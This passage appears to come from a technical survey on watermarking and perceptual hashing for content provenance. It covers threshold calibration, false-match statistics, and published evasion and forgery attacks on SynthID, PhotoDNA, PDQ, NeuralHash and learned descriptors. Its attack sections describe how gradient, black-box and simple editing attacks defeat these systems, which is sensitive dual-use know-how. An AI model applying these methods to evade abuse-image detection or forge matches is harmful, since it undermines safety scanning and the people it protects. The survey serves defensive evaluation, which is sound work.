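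Yang proves that a forger would have to break the signature or the hash function, unless the signer had already signed matching content bits. That exception matters because the scheme tolerates up to 10 changed bits, so a forger could keep a genuine signature and build a different picture with nearly the same coarse structure. This is the same problem as forging a perceptual hash. The signature also doesn't prevent an attacker from removing the watermark.

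Restricting access to the detector is the other main defence. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries and opening the detector only to trusted partners. This makes it harder for an attacker to adjust a picture step by step using the detector's replies, but it does not stop attacks such as MarkNull, which do not use the detector. A closed detector also forces outsiders to trust the company's answers. Ko and Kim propose solving this with publicly verifiable receipts, which a later section covers.

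Operators can repair a decoder more easily than an encoder, because they can update the decoder overnight, but pictures already in circulation keep the old encoder's mark. Gowal and colleagues therefore give priority to threats that only the encoder can address. They accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale.

### Tests of deployed marks

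SynthID is the most widely documented test case. By October 2025, Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. The published evaluation covers SynthID-O, a variant that carries a 136-bit payload and is meant for outside partners. Google's researchers report that it outperformed other watermarks in image quality and in robustness to 30 kinds of ordinary change. But they were testing their own watermark, and the results are not direct measurements of the version in Google's own products.

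Cao and colleagues tested the deployed version of SynthID in August 2026. They generated 20 marked pictures with Google's Imagen 3, applied nine attacks to them, and asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether the mark was still there. Gemini found the mark in all 20 pictures after regeneration with an autoencoder and in none after any of the other eight attacks. This fits Gowal and colleagues' report that Google had specifically hardened SynthID against weak regeneration of that kind.

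Twenty pictures are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Even 20 successes out of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 83%. A chatbot's reply is also a less direct measurement than a detector score. If the result holds up, though, it undermines Google's aim of making large-scale removal too expensive, because the faster version of MarkNull takes half a second per picture on one data-centre processor. Cao and colleagues call their study the first on removing a commercial image watermark, but the University of Waterloo team had already included SynthID in its tests.

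One developer made a less successful attempt by analysing uniform black and white pictures from Gemini. Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?* reports that he identified some of the frequencies the mark uses and could confuse the decoder, but admitted he had not erased the mark. Google disputed that his tool could systematically remove it.

Errors in the other direction have also been reported. In October 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. These five cases don't establish an error rate, and a false detection is only one possible cause. Someone may have edited a genuine photograph with an AI tool before the politician received it, in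 which case the detector would have found a real watermark, but it would be wrong to conclude that the photograph was fake.

Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reported in August 2026 that Google has made its visible watermark optional. The reliability of the invisible mark now matters more, because a viewer who sees no label depends on the detector.

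Outsiders know even less about deployed marks in text, which slightly favour certain word choices according to a secret key. Google uses such a mark in Gemini, and Anthropic has announced one for every Claude model released after 2 August 2026. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the published method, SynthID-Text, on two open models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On computer code, detection was close to chance, because code leaves few choices of wording. They could not test the companies' own systems, for which no public tool exists, and they warn against treating results for a published method as results for a deployed product. The same caution applies to SynthID's image mark. An outside auditor would need the deployed detector's scores, and matching outputs with and without the mark, to measure its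 error rates.

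## Setting the threshold and predicting false matches

The error rate at a given threshold depends on the registry's size and contents and on what people submit, so an operator has to measure it and cannot rely on the rate in the method's documentation.

### Calibrating on content that should not match

The measurement starts with negatives, items that have no counterpart in the registry. They should resemble the content the service will check. If a shop calibrates on holiday snapshots, it will underestimate its false match rate, because product photographs on white backgrounds resemble each other much more than snapshots do.

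The operator then applies to the negatives the processing that real queries are likely to have gone through, such as compression and cropping, and splits them into two halves, keeping all versions of one source item in the same half. The operator searches the registry with the first half, records each query's best score, and sets the threshold so that only an acceptable share of the queries pass. The operator measures the error rate to report on the second half, because the threshold was fitted to the first half and would look too accurate there. Finally, the operator searches with altered copies of registered items to count how many the threshold misses.

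Kazempourradi and colleagues followed this procedure with 1,514 unregistered product photographs, each in its original form and in 35 altered versions. They set each threshold so that 1% of the queries in the first half matched. In the second half, between 0.2% and 1.3% matched, depending on the method.

The same procedure failed for video, where the second half matched several times more often than intended. The 500 queries in the calibration half were 25 versions each of only 20 clips, and versions of one clip tend to match or fail together. If one clip resembles something in the registry and all its versions match, the rate is already 5%. Twenty clips therefore cannot establish a rate of 1%, however many versions the team makes of each. The 95% intervals for the true rate extended to 17%.

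Error margins should therefore be based on the number of sources rather than the number of queries. The team used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole sources at random, with all their versions, and recalculating the threshold each time. For the 64-bit pHash, the measured detection rate was 37.3%, with a bootstrap interval of 0% to 38%. A short code allows only a few possible thresholds, so a slightly different sample can leave none that is strict enough.

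### From one comparison to a whole registry

The pair-level false-match rate p applies to a single comparison, while the query-level rate is the probability that an unregistered query matches anything in the registry. Users experience the query-level rate, which rises as the registry grows. With N references, the expected number of false matches per unregistered query is

E = N · p.

For the benchmark's 98,985 references and a p of one in ten million, E is about 0.01, or one false match per hundred queries. With ten million references and the same threshold, E is 1. Returning E to 0.01 would require a p of one in a billion. The benchmark could not check a threshold that strict because the team required at least five false matches before reporting a result, and would have expected fewer than three from the 2.7 billion comparisons its calibration queries made.

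The probability of at least one false match is never higher than E, even if the comparisons are not independent, but it can be much lower because E is an average. For example, the wavelet hash gave 5,527 of a million photographs the same code, so each photograph in that group matches 5,526 others. This averages about 30 false matches per photograph across the whole collection, yet more than 99% of the photographs are not in the group.

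Even with a low query-level false-match rate, most matches can be wrong if registered content is rare. Suppose a service with the benchmark's registry checks a million pictures a day, and 1,000 of them are altered copies of registered images. At a p of one in ten million, DINOv2-S would detect 612 of the copies and produce about 9,900 false matches, so only 6% of its matches would be correct. Lowering p to one in a hundred million reduces the model's detection rate from 61.2% to 57.1%. The service would lose 41 correct matches a day but avoid about 8,900 false ones, raising the share of correct matches to 37%.

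### Why hash bits are not coin tosses

It is tempting to calculate p from the length of the hash instead of measuring it. If every bit were an independent coin toss, the probability that two unrelated 256-bit codes differ in at most d bits would be

P(d) = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, d)] / 2²⁵⁶,

where C(256, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 256. For d = 31, the distance that vPDQ allows between frames, this gives about 8 × 10⁻³⁸. By the same formula, an operator could accept distances of up to 86 bits and still expect only one false match in ten million comparisons.

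The benchmark's test half involved about 2.7 billion comparisons. At a distance of 31 bits, the formula predicts 2 × 10⁻²⁸ false matches among them, which is effectively none. At the strict threshold the team had calibrated for PDQ, 267 of the 26,820 queries had false matches. That threshold may not have been exactly 31 bits, but even four more bits would raise the prediction only about two thousandfold. Most of the false matches came from near-copies, whose codes share many bits.

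The average and spread of the distances don't reveal this problem. For PDQ, both are almost what random bits would give, because nearly all pairs of photographs are unrelated. False matches come from a few unusually similar pairs. McKeown and Buchanan compared each of their million photographs with 50 others chosen at random, which covers about one in 10,000 of the possible pairs. This sample is enough to describe typical distances, but it misses most near-copies. To find them, an operator has to search the whole registry for the closest match to each negative.

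### Near-copies in a catalogue

Near-copies affected the benchmark's results more than the choice of method did. Before scoring, the team removed items that PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2-B flagged as near-copies of each other, including 486 of the original 2,000 negatives. The team then repeated the evaluation twice, once removing only items that two of the three methods flagged and once removing nothing. The table gives the share of altered copies detected at a pair-level false-match rate of one in ten million.

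| Method | Removed if one method flags it | Removed if two agree | Nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 54.4% | 19.2% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 51.2% | 21.7% |
| ISC21 winner | 75.5% | 66.5% | 21.2% |

With nothing removed, no method in the comparison detected more than 24% of the copies, even at the 1% query-level threshold. The methods still ranked the right original first about as often as before, but the threshold had to be stricter. Roughly a quarter of the negatives now had a near-copy, and a threshold that lets only 1% of queries match has to reject almost all of those negatives. It also rejects any genuine copy that differs from its original as much as a near-copy does. Only lightly altered copies still pass, and all the methods handle those well, so the differences between the methods almost disappear.

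The main results probably overstate the accuracy of the methods used to remove near-copies. If SSCD alone gave two different products a high score, the team deleted an item that SSCD would have matched wrongly. Under the looser rule, such items stayed in, and SSCD's lead over PDQ shrank from 22 percentage points to 4. An operator can avoid this circularity by having people judge a sample of the highest-scoring pairs.

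Operators can also group all variants of a design under one registry entry, so that a match with any of them counts as correct. A service that needs to distinguish between variants must either accept missing more copies or return a list of candidates instead of a single match.

Audio collections have the same problem. The benchmark's music archive listed some recordings under two track numbers. Chromaprint's detection rate rose from 36.4% to 70.4% after the team corrected for this.

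### Unforced matches between faces

Portraits resemble each other even when they show different people. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, USENIX Security 2026) reports how this resemblance affects NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 celebrity portraits and the same number of photographs without people. They did not alter the images to manipulate their hashes, as an attacker constructing false matches would.

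If NeuralHash's 96 bits were fair and independent, we would expect the first exact match between two different pictures after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) pictures. Among the portraits, the first match came after about 2¹⁶ (roughly 70,000). The full set contained 12 such matches, involving 24 portraits. Heavy blurring raised the number of matches to 270. The photographs without people produced no matches with either function.

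Uneven bits explain a small part of the gap. If bit i equals 1 in a share pᵢ of the pictures, two pictures agree on it with probability

pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)².

Two pictures agree on a bit half the time if it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 68% of the time if it equals 1 in 80% of pictures. Among portraits, 30 of the 96 bits equaled 1 in less than 35% or more than 65% of pictures. Multiplying the agreement probabilities for all 96 bits lowers the expected number of pictures before a false match from 2⁴⁸ to 2⁴³·⁵, which is still 12 trillion. The rest of the gap must come from correlations between bits. About 14% of bit pairs had equal values in fewer than 40% or more than 60% of portraits, compared with 0.2% for photographs without people.

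PhotoDNA's threshold is an L2 distance between two hashes. At a threshold of 150, the first false match came after about 131,000 (2¹⁷) portraits and was the only one in the set. At 175, the first came after about 25,000 (2¹⁴·⁶) portraits, and the set had 32 false matches in total.

Microsoft has not disclosed its PhotoDNA thresholds, so these come from earlier research, and the results do not give the error rate of any live PhotoDNA service. For NeuralHash, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical codes as matches. Apple's documents describe accepting close ones too, which would add false matches and reduce missed ones. The portraits are mostly frontal, and more than 70% show white people. The researchers had no access to abuse images. They argue that faces are common both in such images and on phones, which makes portraits a relevant test but not a substitute for abuse images.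 They report that Apple reproduced all of their NeuralHash results.

False matches also occur in images other than faces. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of different pictures in ImageNet, a general image collection, that have identical NeuralHash codes. This predates the 2026 paper's claim to be the first to show such naturally occurring exact collisions.

The paper contrasts its error rates with an often-repeated estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly flags no more than one image in 50 billion. But its rates are the share of pictures that collide with at least one other picture in the set, and this share grows with the size of the set. For NeuralHash, it is 0.01% for the portraits tested and a projected 5.5% for a set of 100 million. The rate per pair of pictures is a steadier measure. The portraits form about 20 billion pairs, so the single PhotoDNA match at a threshold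 of 150 suggests a rate of about one in 20 billion, and the 32 matches at 175 suggest one in 640 million.

If the estimate of one in 50 billion refers to single comparisons, one false match is too few to refute it at a threshold of 150, though the rate at 175 is clearly higher. But the original 2008 requirement concerned the rate of misclassifying an image, and a service compares each image with its whole registry. With a million references and a pair-level rate of one in 20 billion, about one portrait in 20,000 would match by mistake, far more than the estimate. The published source for the estimate gives no measurement method.

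PhotoDNA missed 24% of 4,629 similar portraits at a threshold of 150 and 18% at 175, and NeuralHash gave different codes to 65% of them. These figures may overstate missed matches for a service that looks for copies of one particular photograph. The researchers counted some pictures with very close poses as similar, and these may be separate photographs that the service would not want to match.

### Requiring several matches

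A service can require several matches before it acts. Apple engineers have mentioned a minimum of about 30 matching images per account. If an account holds 10,000 portraits and the registry holds a million, NeuralHash's measured false-match rate of about six in ten billion per pair gives an expected 5.9 false matches. If false matches were independent, the probability of reaching 30 would be about one in a trillion.

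But people often take several nearly identical pictures in a row. If the 10,000 portraits came in groups of ten that always matched or failed together, three matching groups would be enough to reach the threshold, and the probability would rise to about 2%. This assumption is extreme, since NeuralHash often distinguishes even similar portraits, but it shows how much the safeguard depends on matches being independent. An operator should test such a rule on whole albums rather than randomly mixed pictures.

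### Checking a watermark against an expected payload

Coin-toss arithmetic works better for watermarks, because the operator can choose payloads at random. In an expected-payload test, the checker already knows which payload the file should carry and counts how many decoded bits agree with it. If unmarked content agrees on each of n bits with probability ½, the probability of at least k agreements is

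P(k, n) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ.

The Watermark Anything Model embeds 32 bits. For k = 30, the sum is 496 + 32 + 1 = 529, and dividing by 2³² gives a false-match probability of about one in eight million. For k = 29, the probability is 1.3 in a million. An operator who wants at most one false match in a million must therefore require at least 30 matching bits. The same calculation gives k = 167 for PixelSeal's 256 bits and k = 74 for TrustMark's 100.

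A 16-bit payload such as AudioSeal's cannot reach this rate, which takes at least 20 bits. Even if the checker requires all 16 bits to agree, a match occurs by chance with probability 1/65,536, or about 15 in a million.

The formula works even if the decoder's output is biased toward 0 or 1. If the payload is chosen at random, independently of the content, each of its bits matches the decoded bit half the time, averaged over all possible payloads. A payload that happens to resemble the decoder's usual output on unmarked content would cause more false matches, so an operator should test payloads against unmarked content before issuing them. The argument is less exact for TrustMark, because 39 of its 100 bits are used for error correction and the version number and are not chosen at random.

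Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded 85 unmarked images, each in four versions, and compared every result with the image's assigned payload and 50 unrelated ones. For PixelSeal, the best match agreed on 158 of 256 bits. Random guessing would reach 158 matching bits about twice in that many comparisons, so the result fits the formula. None of the image watermarks reached its threshold on any of the 85 images.

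A service that does not know which payload to expect can compare the decoded bits with every payload it has issued, but each payload adds another chance of a false match, as each entry in a registry does. With a million payloads and a false-match rate of one in a million for each, E can be as high as 1. Raising PixelSeal's threshold from 167 to 184 bits lowers the rate for each payload to about one in a trillion, and E to about one in a million. The higher threshold reduces detection only slightly after ordinary compression, because nearly all of PixelSeal's bits remain readable.

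TrustMark's own detector uses a much weaker rule and reports a watermark whenever its error correction succeeds, regardless of the payload. For 5.9% to 15.3% of the unmarked images, depending on the TrustMark variant, it reported a watermark on at least one of the four versions. The expected-payload test produced no false matches on the same decoded bits.

The difference arises because the expected-payload test accepts only bits close to one codeword, while the detector accepts bits close to any of 2⁶¹ valid ones. If the code corrects up to five errors in 96 bits, random bits decode to a given codeword with probability 8 × 10⁻²² and to some valid codeword with probability 0.2%. The measured rate was higher, at 2% to 4% of individual decodes, so the real decoder must accept more than this simple model allows or receive bits that are not random. A service that uses TrustMark should check every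 decoded payload against its list of issued ones before trusting it.

### How many clean trials support a claim

A test without false matches does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false match in m independent sources is (1 − p)ᵐ. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is the value of p at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/m).

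The table applies this formula to the benchmark's watermark tests and to two target rates.

| Test or target | Sources without a false match | Upper limit of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Video watermarks, expected payload | 6 | 45.9% |
| AudioSeal and WavMark, own detectors | 46 | 7.7% |
| Image watermarks, expected payload | 85 | 4.2% |
| Target of one in a thousand | 3,688 | 0.1% |
| Target of one in a million | 3.69 million | 0.0001% |

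Counting every version of the 85 images as a separate trial would give 340 trials and an upper limit of 1.1% on the false-match rate, but the extra trials reuse the same pictures. To support a false-match rate of one in a thousand, the operator needs 3,688 sources if there are no false matches and about 5,570 if there is one.

Few operators can collect millions of independent sources, so a claimed false-match rate of one in a million usually rests on the binomial formula. The trials can reveal that the formula's assumptions are badly wrong, but they cannot confirm a rate that low. Perceptual hashes and learned descriptors have no such formula, so operators using them can claim only rates that they have enough negatives to measure.

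## Testing hashes and fingerprints against deliberate changes

To measure how well a fingerprint resists attack, a tester has to search for a change that defeats it, as an attacker would. Since 2022, researchers have done this for PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, with results ranging from almost complete failure to strong resistance, sometimes for the same hash.

### Evasion and forgery as optimisation problems

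Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one, H the fingerprint, D the distance between two fingerprints and t the threshold. V measures the visible difference between two pictures. An attacker who wants to evade a match tries to

minimise V(x, x′) subject to D(H(x′), H(x)) > t.

In a forgery, x is an innocent picture and r is the stored code of some reference. The attacker tries to

minimise V(x, x′) subject to D(H(x′), r) ≤ t.

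Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255 in both cases. The forger needs the code r but not the picture behind it. Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks appear below, state the problem this way. A tester can instead fix the largest permitted change and count how often an attack succeeds within it. This makes success rates easier to compare, because an attacker who may change a picture without limit will nearly always succeed.

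A looser threshold makes evasion harder and forgery easier. Two unrelated PDQ codes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits. At a threshold of 31 bits, an evader has to flip 32 bits and can choose the ones closest to their boundaries, while a forger has to correct at least 97 of the 128 differing bits. At a threshold of 91 bits, the evader has to flip 92 bits and the forger has to correct only 37.

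### Why gradients help an attacker

A method is differentiable if its output changes smoothly with the pixels, so that an attacker can calculate how much each pixel matters. Suppose s(x) is the similarity between a picture and a reference. If the attacker changes each of the n pixel values by a small amount δᵢ, the similarity changes by about

s(x + δ) − s(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the similarity for value i. The list of these slopes is the gradient. An attacker who knows it can choose the sign of every change so that all the terms push in the same direction. With a limit of ε per value, the total effect is then ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, with a typical total of only ε√(g₁² + … + gₙ²).

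If all the slopes are equally steep, the chosen change has √n times the effect of the random one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is 388. The factor is lower in a real network, where some slopes are much steeper than others, and the formula holds only for small changes. Still, the formula shows how a fingerprint can tolerate visible noise but fail against a chosen change of 2 grey levels.

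A hash is still vulnerable to attack even though rounding to bits removes the gradient. In the four-pixel average hash described earlier, the first pixel's bit doesn't change until the pixel crosses the mean, so the bit has no useful slope. The pixel's distance from the mean does have a useful slope, which an attacker can use to work out which way to change the pixel. Attackers therefore replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation, called a surrogate, and calculate gradients through that. If the surrogate is inaccurate, an attack can succeed on it but fail on the real hash.

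An attacker without access to the hash function's internals can estimate its gradients by submitting slightly different pictures and comparing the hashes returned. This takes many queries because each one gives little information.

### What a test report has to state

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's goal and access. Access includes what the attacker sees (the fingerprint itself, a score, or only a yes or no) and how many queries the attacker may make. A limit of a few thousand queries is realistic for a server that blocks suspicious accounts, but not for a program that the attacker can run at home.

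The report also has to give the limit on the change, along with the image size and pixel scale. It has to give the threshold and the false-match rate at that threshold too, because without that rate a tester can make a hash look resistant to evasion by choosing a very loose threshold.

The tester should run the real extractor on the saved file. Attack programs often work with fractional pixel values, and saving the picture rounds them to whole grey levels, which can undo part of a small change. In forgery tests, Kazempourradi and colleagues also required the target to rank first in the full registry, because a forged picture that is closer to another reference is matched to the wrong record.

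Tests of evasion need a similar check, because an altered picture that no longer matches its own reference may match another one, and the service would still flag it. Zhang and colleagues compared their altered pictures with databases of up to 50,000 images, using stricter thresholds than in their main test, and found that few matched any image. The number of accidental matches rose with the size of the database.

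Small samples limit what a test can establish. If an attack fails on all 100 pictures tested, its true success rate could still be as high as 3.6%, by the formula used for clean trials in the previous section.

### The first attacks on deployed hashes

Apple's 2021 proposal to scan photographs on users' devices made these attacks a practical concern. Jain and colleagues (2022) studied evasion of older hashes, including pHash, aHash, dHash and PDQ. Imperial College London's blog post on the work, *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust*, explains that the attacker needed only black-box access. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) report that the team's attack had a 73% success rate against PDQ, with up to eight million queries.

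Struppek and colleagues (2022) attacked NeuralHash with full knowledge of its network. They altered pictures imperceptibly so that each one's hash matched that of an unrelated picture. Zhang and colleagues note that Struppek's team could also evade detection with simple image transformations.

Prokos and colleagues (2023) pursued both goals against PhotoDNA and PDQ, without using the internals of either. Madden and colleagues report that the attack, tested on only 30 images, forged PhotoDNA matches for 83% of them with about two million queries and PDQ matches for all of them with about 600,000. Zhang and colleagues give the PhotoDNA rate as 90% and the time as about four hours per image on a graphics processor. At that speed, an attacker could target individual images but not process a large collection.

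### Faster attacks on four hashes

Zhang and colleagues made the attack more efficient by matching the scale of their changes to the scale at which each hash measures the image. For PDQ and pHash, each element of the change spreads over the whole image. For PhotoDNA, each element covers one part of the image, and for NeuralHash, a single pixel. They used gradients only for NeuralHash and treated the other three hashes as black boxes.

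They tested evasion on 50 ImageNet photographs and forgery on 50 pairs. The table gives the results for attacks that minimised the L2 distance between the original and altered picture. PhotoDNA's threshold uses a different scale from the others because its hash is a list of numbers.

| Hash | Threshold | Evasion succeeded | L2 change | Forgery succeeded | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 12 bits | 100% | 66 | 100% | 79 |
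| PDQ | 92 bits | 100% | 73 | 100% | 77 |
| PhotoDNA | 3,855 | 100% | 47 | 100% | 78 |
| NeuralHash | 17 bits | 100% | 31 | 98% | 49 |

The thresholds are much looser than a large service could use. Zhang and colleagues set them at the smallest distance between any two of 157 different pictures. Those pictures form only 12,246 pairs, far too few to reveal matches that occur once in ten million comparisons. Even if PDQ's bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated codes would differ in fewer than 92 bits about twice in a million comparisons. With the benchmark's 98,985 references, that would produce about one false match for every five queries, before counting near-copies.

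A workable threshold would be lower, which would make evasion easier than in this test and forgery harder. When the team lowered the PhotoDNA threshold from 3,855 to 1,800, forgery still succeeded every time, but the average number of optimisation rounds rose from about 550 to 1,518 and the L2 change from 78 to 96.

The attacks also had no fixed limit on visible change. Zhang and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, an L2 change of 73 in a colour picture of 500 by 375 pixels would correspond to a typical change of about 25 per colour value on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The photographs may have had a different size, but changes of this order would be visible in most pictures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they put success and speed before image quality. A slower search for PDQ forgeries lowered LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical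 pictures, from 0.42 to 0.29, but raised the time per picture from about 4 minutes to 45.

The same caution applies to their comparison with Prokos and colleagues. At a PhotoDNA threshold of 1,800, the new attack took half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor, while the earlier one took four hours on a graphics processor. But the new attack changed the picture more than twice as much, with an L2 change of 96 compared with 43, so some of its speed may come from accepting more damage to the picture.

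Researchers are also automating the design of attacks, and a preprint from July 2026 describes attacks that a program evolves without human guidance.

### PhotoDNA with its structure known

The March 2026 description of PhotoDNA by Deryck and colleagues helped attackers more than faster search did. Anyone who knows that the function is piecewise linear can calculate changes to a picture instead of guessing, because standard optimisation methods handle linear relations between pixels and outputs well. The hash has 144 values and a picture has many thousands of pixels, so a great many different pictures share each hash.

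Deryck and colleagues ran evasion and forgery attacks on both PhotoDNA and their reconstruction of it. They report success rates at or near 100%, in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. Earlier attacks had produced only close hashes, but theirs also produced identical ones, both by altering two pictures together and by altering a picture to match the hash of a given image. The altered picture looks better if the attacker accepts a close hash instead of an identical one.

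A service that relies on PhotoDNA can make ordinary forgery harder by lowering its matching threshold. This does not prevent forgeries whose hashes are identical to the target's, because a distance of zero passes any threshold. The service would need some other check on the picture to catch those.

CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the deployed version. It adds that the public account omits details for safety reasons, so outsiders do not know which attacks Microsoft confirmed. In their separate paper on faces that match without deliberate changes, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their discussions with Microsoft about PhotoDNA's shortcomings as constructive.

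### Learned descriptors and hashes under the same limits

The soft-binding benchmark allows a direct comparison between methods because Kazempourradi and colleagues gave every attacker the same budgets. They attacked learned descriptors using the networks' own gradients, and hashes using surrogates. They set the thresholds to allow one false match in ten million comparisons for evasion and one in a million for forgery. Forgery rates would be the same or lower at the stricter evasion threshold.

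The table sets these results beside each method's detection rate for ordinary copies from the earlier comparison. Each attack result comes from 100 pictures.

| Method | Ordinary copies detected | Evaded at 2 grey levels | Forged at 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 75.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 100% | 97% |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 100% | 36% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 22% | 6% (at 16 levels) |
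| ISCC | 42.7% | 81% | 4% (at 16 levels) |
| OpenCLIP | 35.6% | 100% | 5% |

Evasion succeeded against every learned descriptor at the smallest perturbation budget. Reducing DINOv2-S descriptors to 256 bits with a secret projection did not help against an attacker with full knowledge, because the attack used the values before rounding.

The attack evaded PDQ for 22% of pictures at 2 grey levels, 56% at 4 and 97% at 8. It evaded pHash for 74% at 2 levels. The difference probably comes from code length. A 64-bit hash needs a very strict threshold to keep false matches to one in ten million, so an attacker needs to flip only a few bits. ISCC has the same problem. Small changes to a white margin also disturb its border trimming, and random noise probably does too.

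A transfer attack was much less effective against the hashes. The team designed changes of up to 8 grey levels against DINOv2-S, SSCD and OpenCLIP together, then tried them on all the methods. The changes evaded every version of DINOv2 and SSCD, but only the success against the other versions of DINOv2 shows transfer, because the team had designed the changes against DINOv2-S and SSCD directly. They evaded the ISC21 winner for 10% of pictures, and evaded PDQ and the 256-bit pHash for none. ISCC failed for about half of the pictures at every budget, again because of the trimming.

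The failure against PDQ is plausible because a network can react to fine patterns that PDQ averages away. This should give an operator some reassurance only if attackers don't know the service uses PDQ. Once they know, they can run its public code and attack it directly.

### Why the best copy detectors were the easiest to forge

With changes limited to 4 grey levels, forgery succeeded for 87% of pictures against the ISC21 winner and 60% against SSCD. With a limit of 8 levels, the rates were 100% and 97%. These two networks also detected the largest number of ordinary copies.

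Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute this to contrastive training, which makes the similarity change gradually as the picture does. This smoothness lets the network recognise a heavily edited copy, but it also gives an attacker a gradient to follow from an unrelated picture all the way to the target.

Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation. OpenCLIP is also a smooth network, and evasion worked just as well against it, but forgery succeeded for only 5% of pictures. The similarity threshold probably accounts for part of the difference, because OpenCLIP separates different products less well than SSCD does and so needs a much higher threshold. For example, a forger would have to bring the descriptor within 53 degrees of the target to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6, but within 18 degrees to reach 0.95. The benchmark did not test this explanation, which would require forging against each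 network at several thresholds.

PDQ is hard to forge for a different reason. The forger has to push dozens of particular coefficients across the median while keeping the changes to the picture small. Every pixel contributes to all of those coefficients, so a change that corrects one bit can spoil another. Even with a budget of 16 grey levels, which lowered the picture's PSNR to 28.9 decibels, the attack forged only 6% of matches (95% interval about 2% to 13%, from 100 pictures).

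An operator choosing between PDQ and SSCD therefore has to decide whether missed copies or forged matches would do more harm. SSCD misses fewer cropped and edited copies, but a capable attacker can make almost any picture match someone else's record. PDQ makes such forgeries much harder but misses many ordinary copies.

### Small edits that need no gradients

The limits on pixel changes in these tests are appropriate for an attacker who wants the altered picture to look identical to the original. Someone who republishes a film or song usually only needs to keep it enjoyable, so they can use edits that shift the content slightly.

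For audio, Kazempourradi and colleagues used gradients to attack CLAP, a network that describes the content of a sound. The attack evaded CLAP on all 60 tracks at every limit on the added signal's strength, including one where the signal had only about a ten-thousandth of the music's power. It transferred poorly to fingerprints that identify particular recordings. Chromaprint still matched every track, while audfprint and the ISCC audio code missed 12% and 27% of the tracks, respectively, and only when the added signal was 100 times as strong.

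The team then searched for the smallest change in pitch or tempo that broke each match. For Chromaprint, audfprint and the ISCC code, the median pitch change was a quarter of a semitone, the smallest step tested, which moves a 440 hertz tone to 446 hertz. A tempo change of 2% was enough for audfprint and the ISCC code, and 5% for Chromaprint. Breaking CLAP's matches took a pitch change of two semitones or a tempo change of 10%, which listeners would hear.

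Video gave a similar result. Gradient attacks on 30 clips evaded DINOv2-S and SSCD on every clip at 4 grey levels. The same clips still matched with vPDQ, TMK+PDQF and the ISCC video codes, even at 8 levels. But the median match failed for all of these hashes after a centred crop that kept 90% of the width and height. On still photographs, the same crop changed about 83 of PDQ's 256 bits, over the 31 that vPDQ accepts per frame. SSCD and averaged DINOv2-S descriptors still matched after this crop, but their median match failed when the crop kept 80%.

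Speed changes had the opposite effect. TMK+PDQF and the 256-bit ISCC code still matched all 30 clips at twice the speed, because the remaining frames were unchanged. DINOv2-S and SSCD failed at a median speed-up of 10% when the program matched their frames in sequence. No video fingerprint in the benchmark survived both a small crop and a white-box attack. These video tests used the same loose threshold as the earlier comparison, so the hashes might have missed more attacked clips at a stricter threshold.

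Madden and colleagues found that still images have the same weakness. When they rotated 1,000 pictures by random angles, at least 30% of the hash bits changed for every picture with PDQ and PhotoDNA, and for 96% of pictures with NeuralHash. Darkening the corners, as some photo filters do, changed that many bits in 94% of PhotoDNA hashes, 57% of NeuralHash hashes and 44% of PDQ hashes. Compression and resizing never did. A hash that withstands elaborate black-box attacks can therefore still fail against a simple one-click edit.

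### How much a stored code reveals

To test whether images could be reconstructed from their fingerprints, Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a decoder network on the fingerprints of 100,000 product photographs. They then used it to reconstruct 64-by-64-pixel thumbnails of 5,000 registered photographs that were not in the training set. Thumbnails made from learned descriptors showed the colours, layout and kind of object.

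To measure what an attacker could learn, the team used each thumbnail to search for its original among the 5,000 images. Random guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time.

| Fingerprint | Originals identified | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 1.9% | 95 times |
| DINOv2-S | 1.7% | 85 times |
| SSCD | 0.9% | 45 times |
| DINOv2-S, secret projection, key known | 0.8% | 40 times |
| PDQ | 0.2% | 10 times |
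| DINOv2-S, secret projection, wrong key | 0.0% | no better |

Even at the highest rate, the attacker failed to identify 98% of the pictures. But a thumbnail can reveal something private just by showing what kind of object a picture contains. The danger is greater in provenance systems because anyone who has the signed manifest can read the fingerprint in it.

Madden and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. Their decoder recovered little of the images in STL-10, a varied set of animals and vehicles, even after they converted the pictures to black and white. It did better on handwritten digits and celebrity portraits, mainly with PhotoDNA's longer hash. But they argue that it had mostly learned what a typical digit or face looks like, and they could not recognise the people in the reconstructed portraits.

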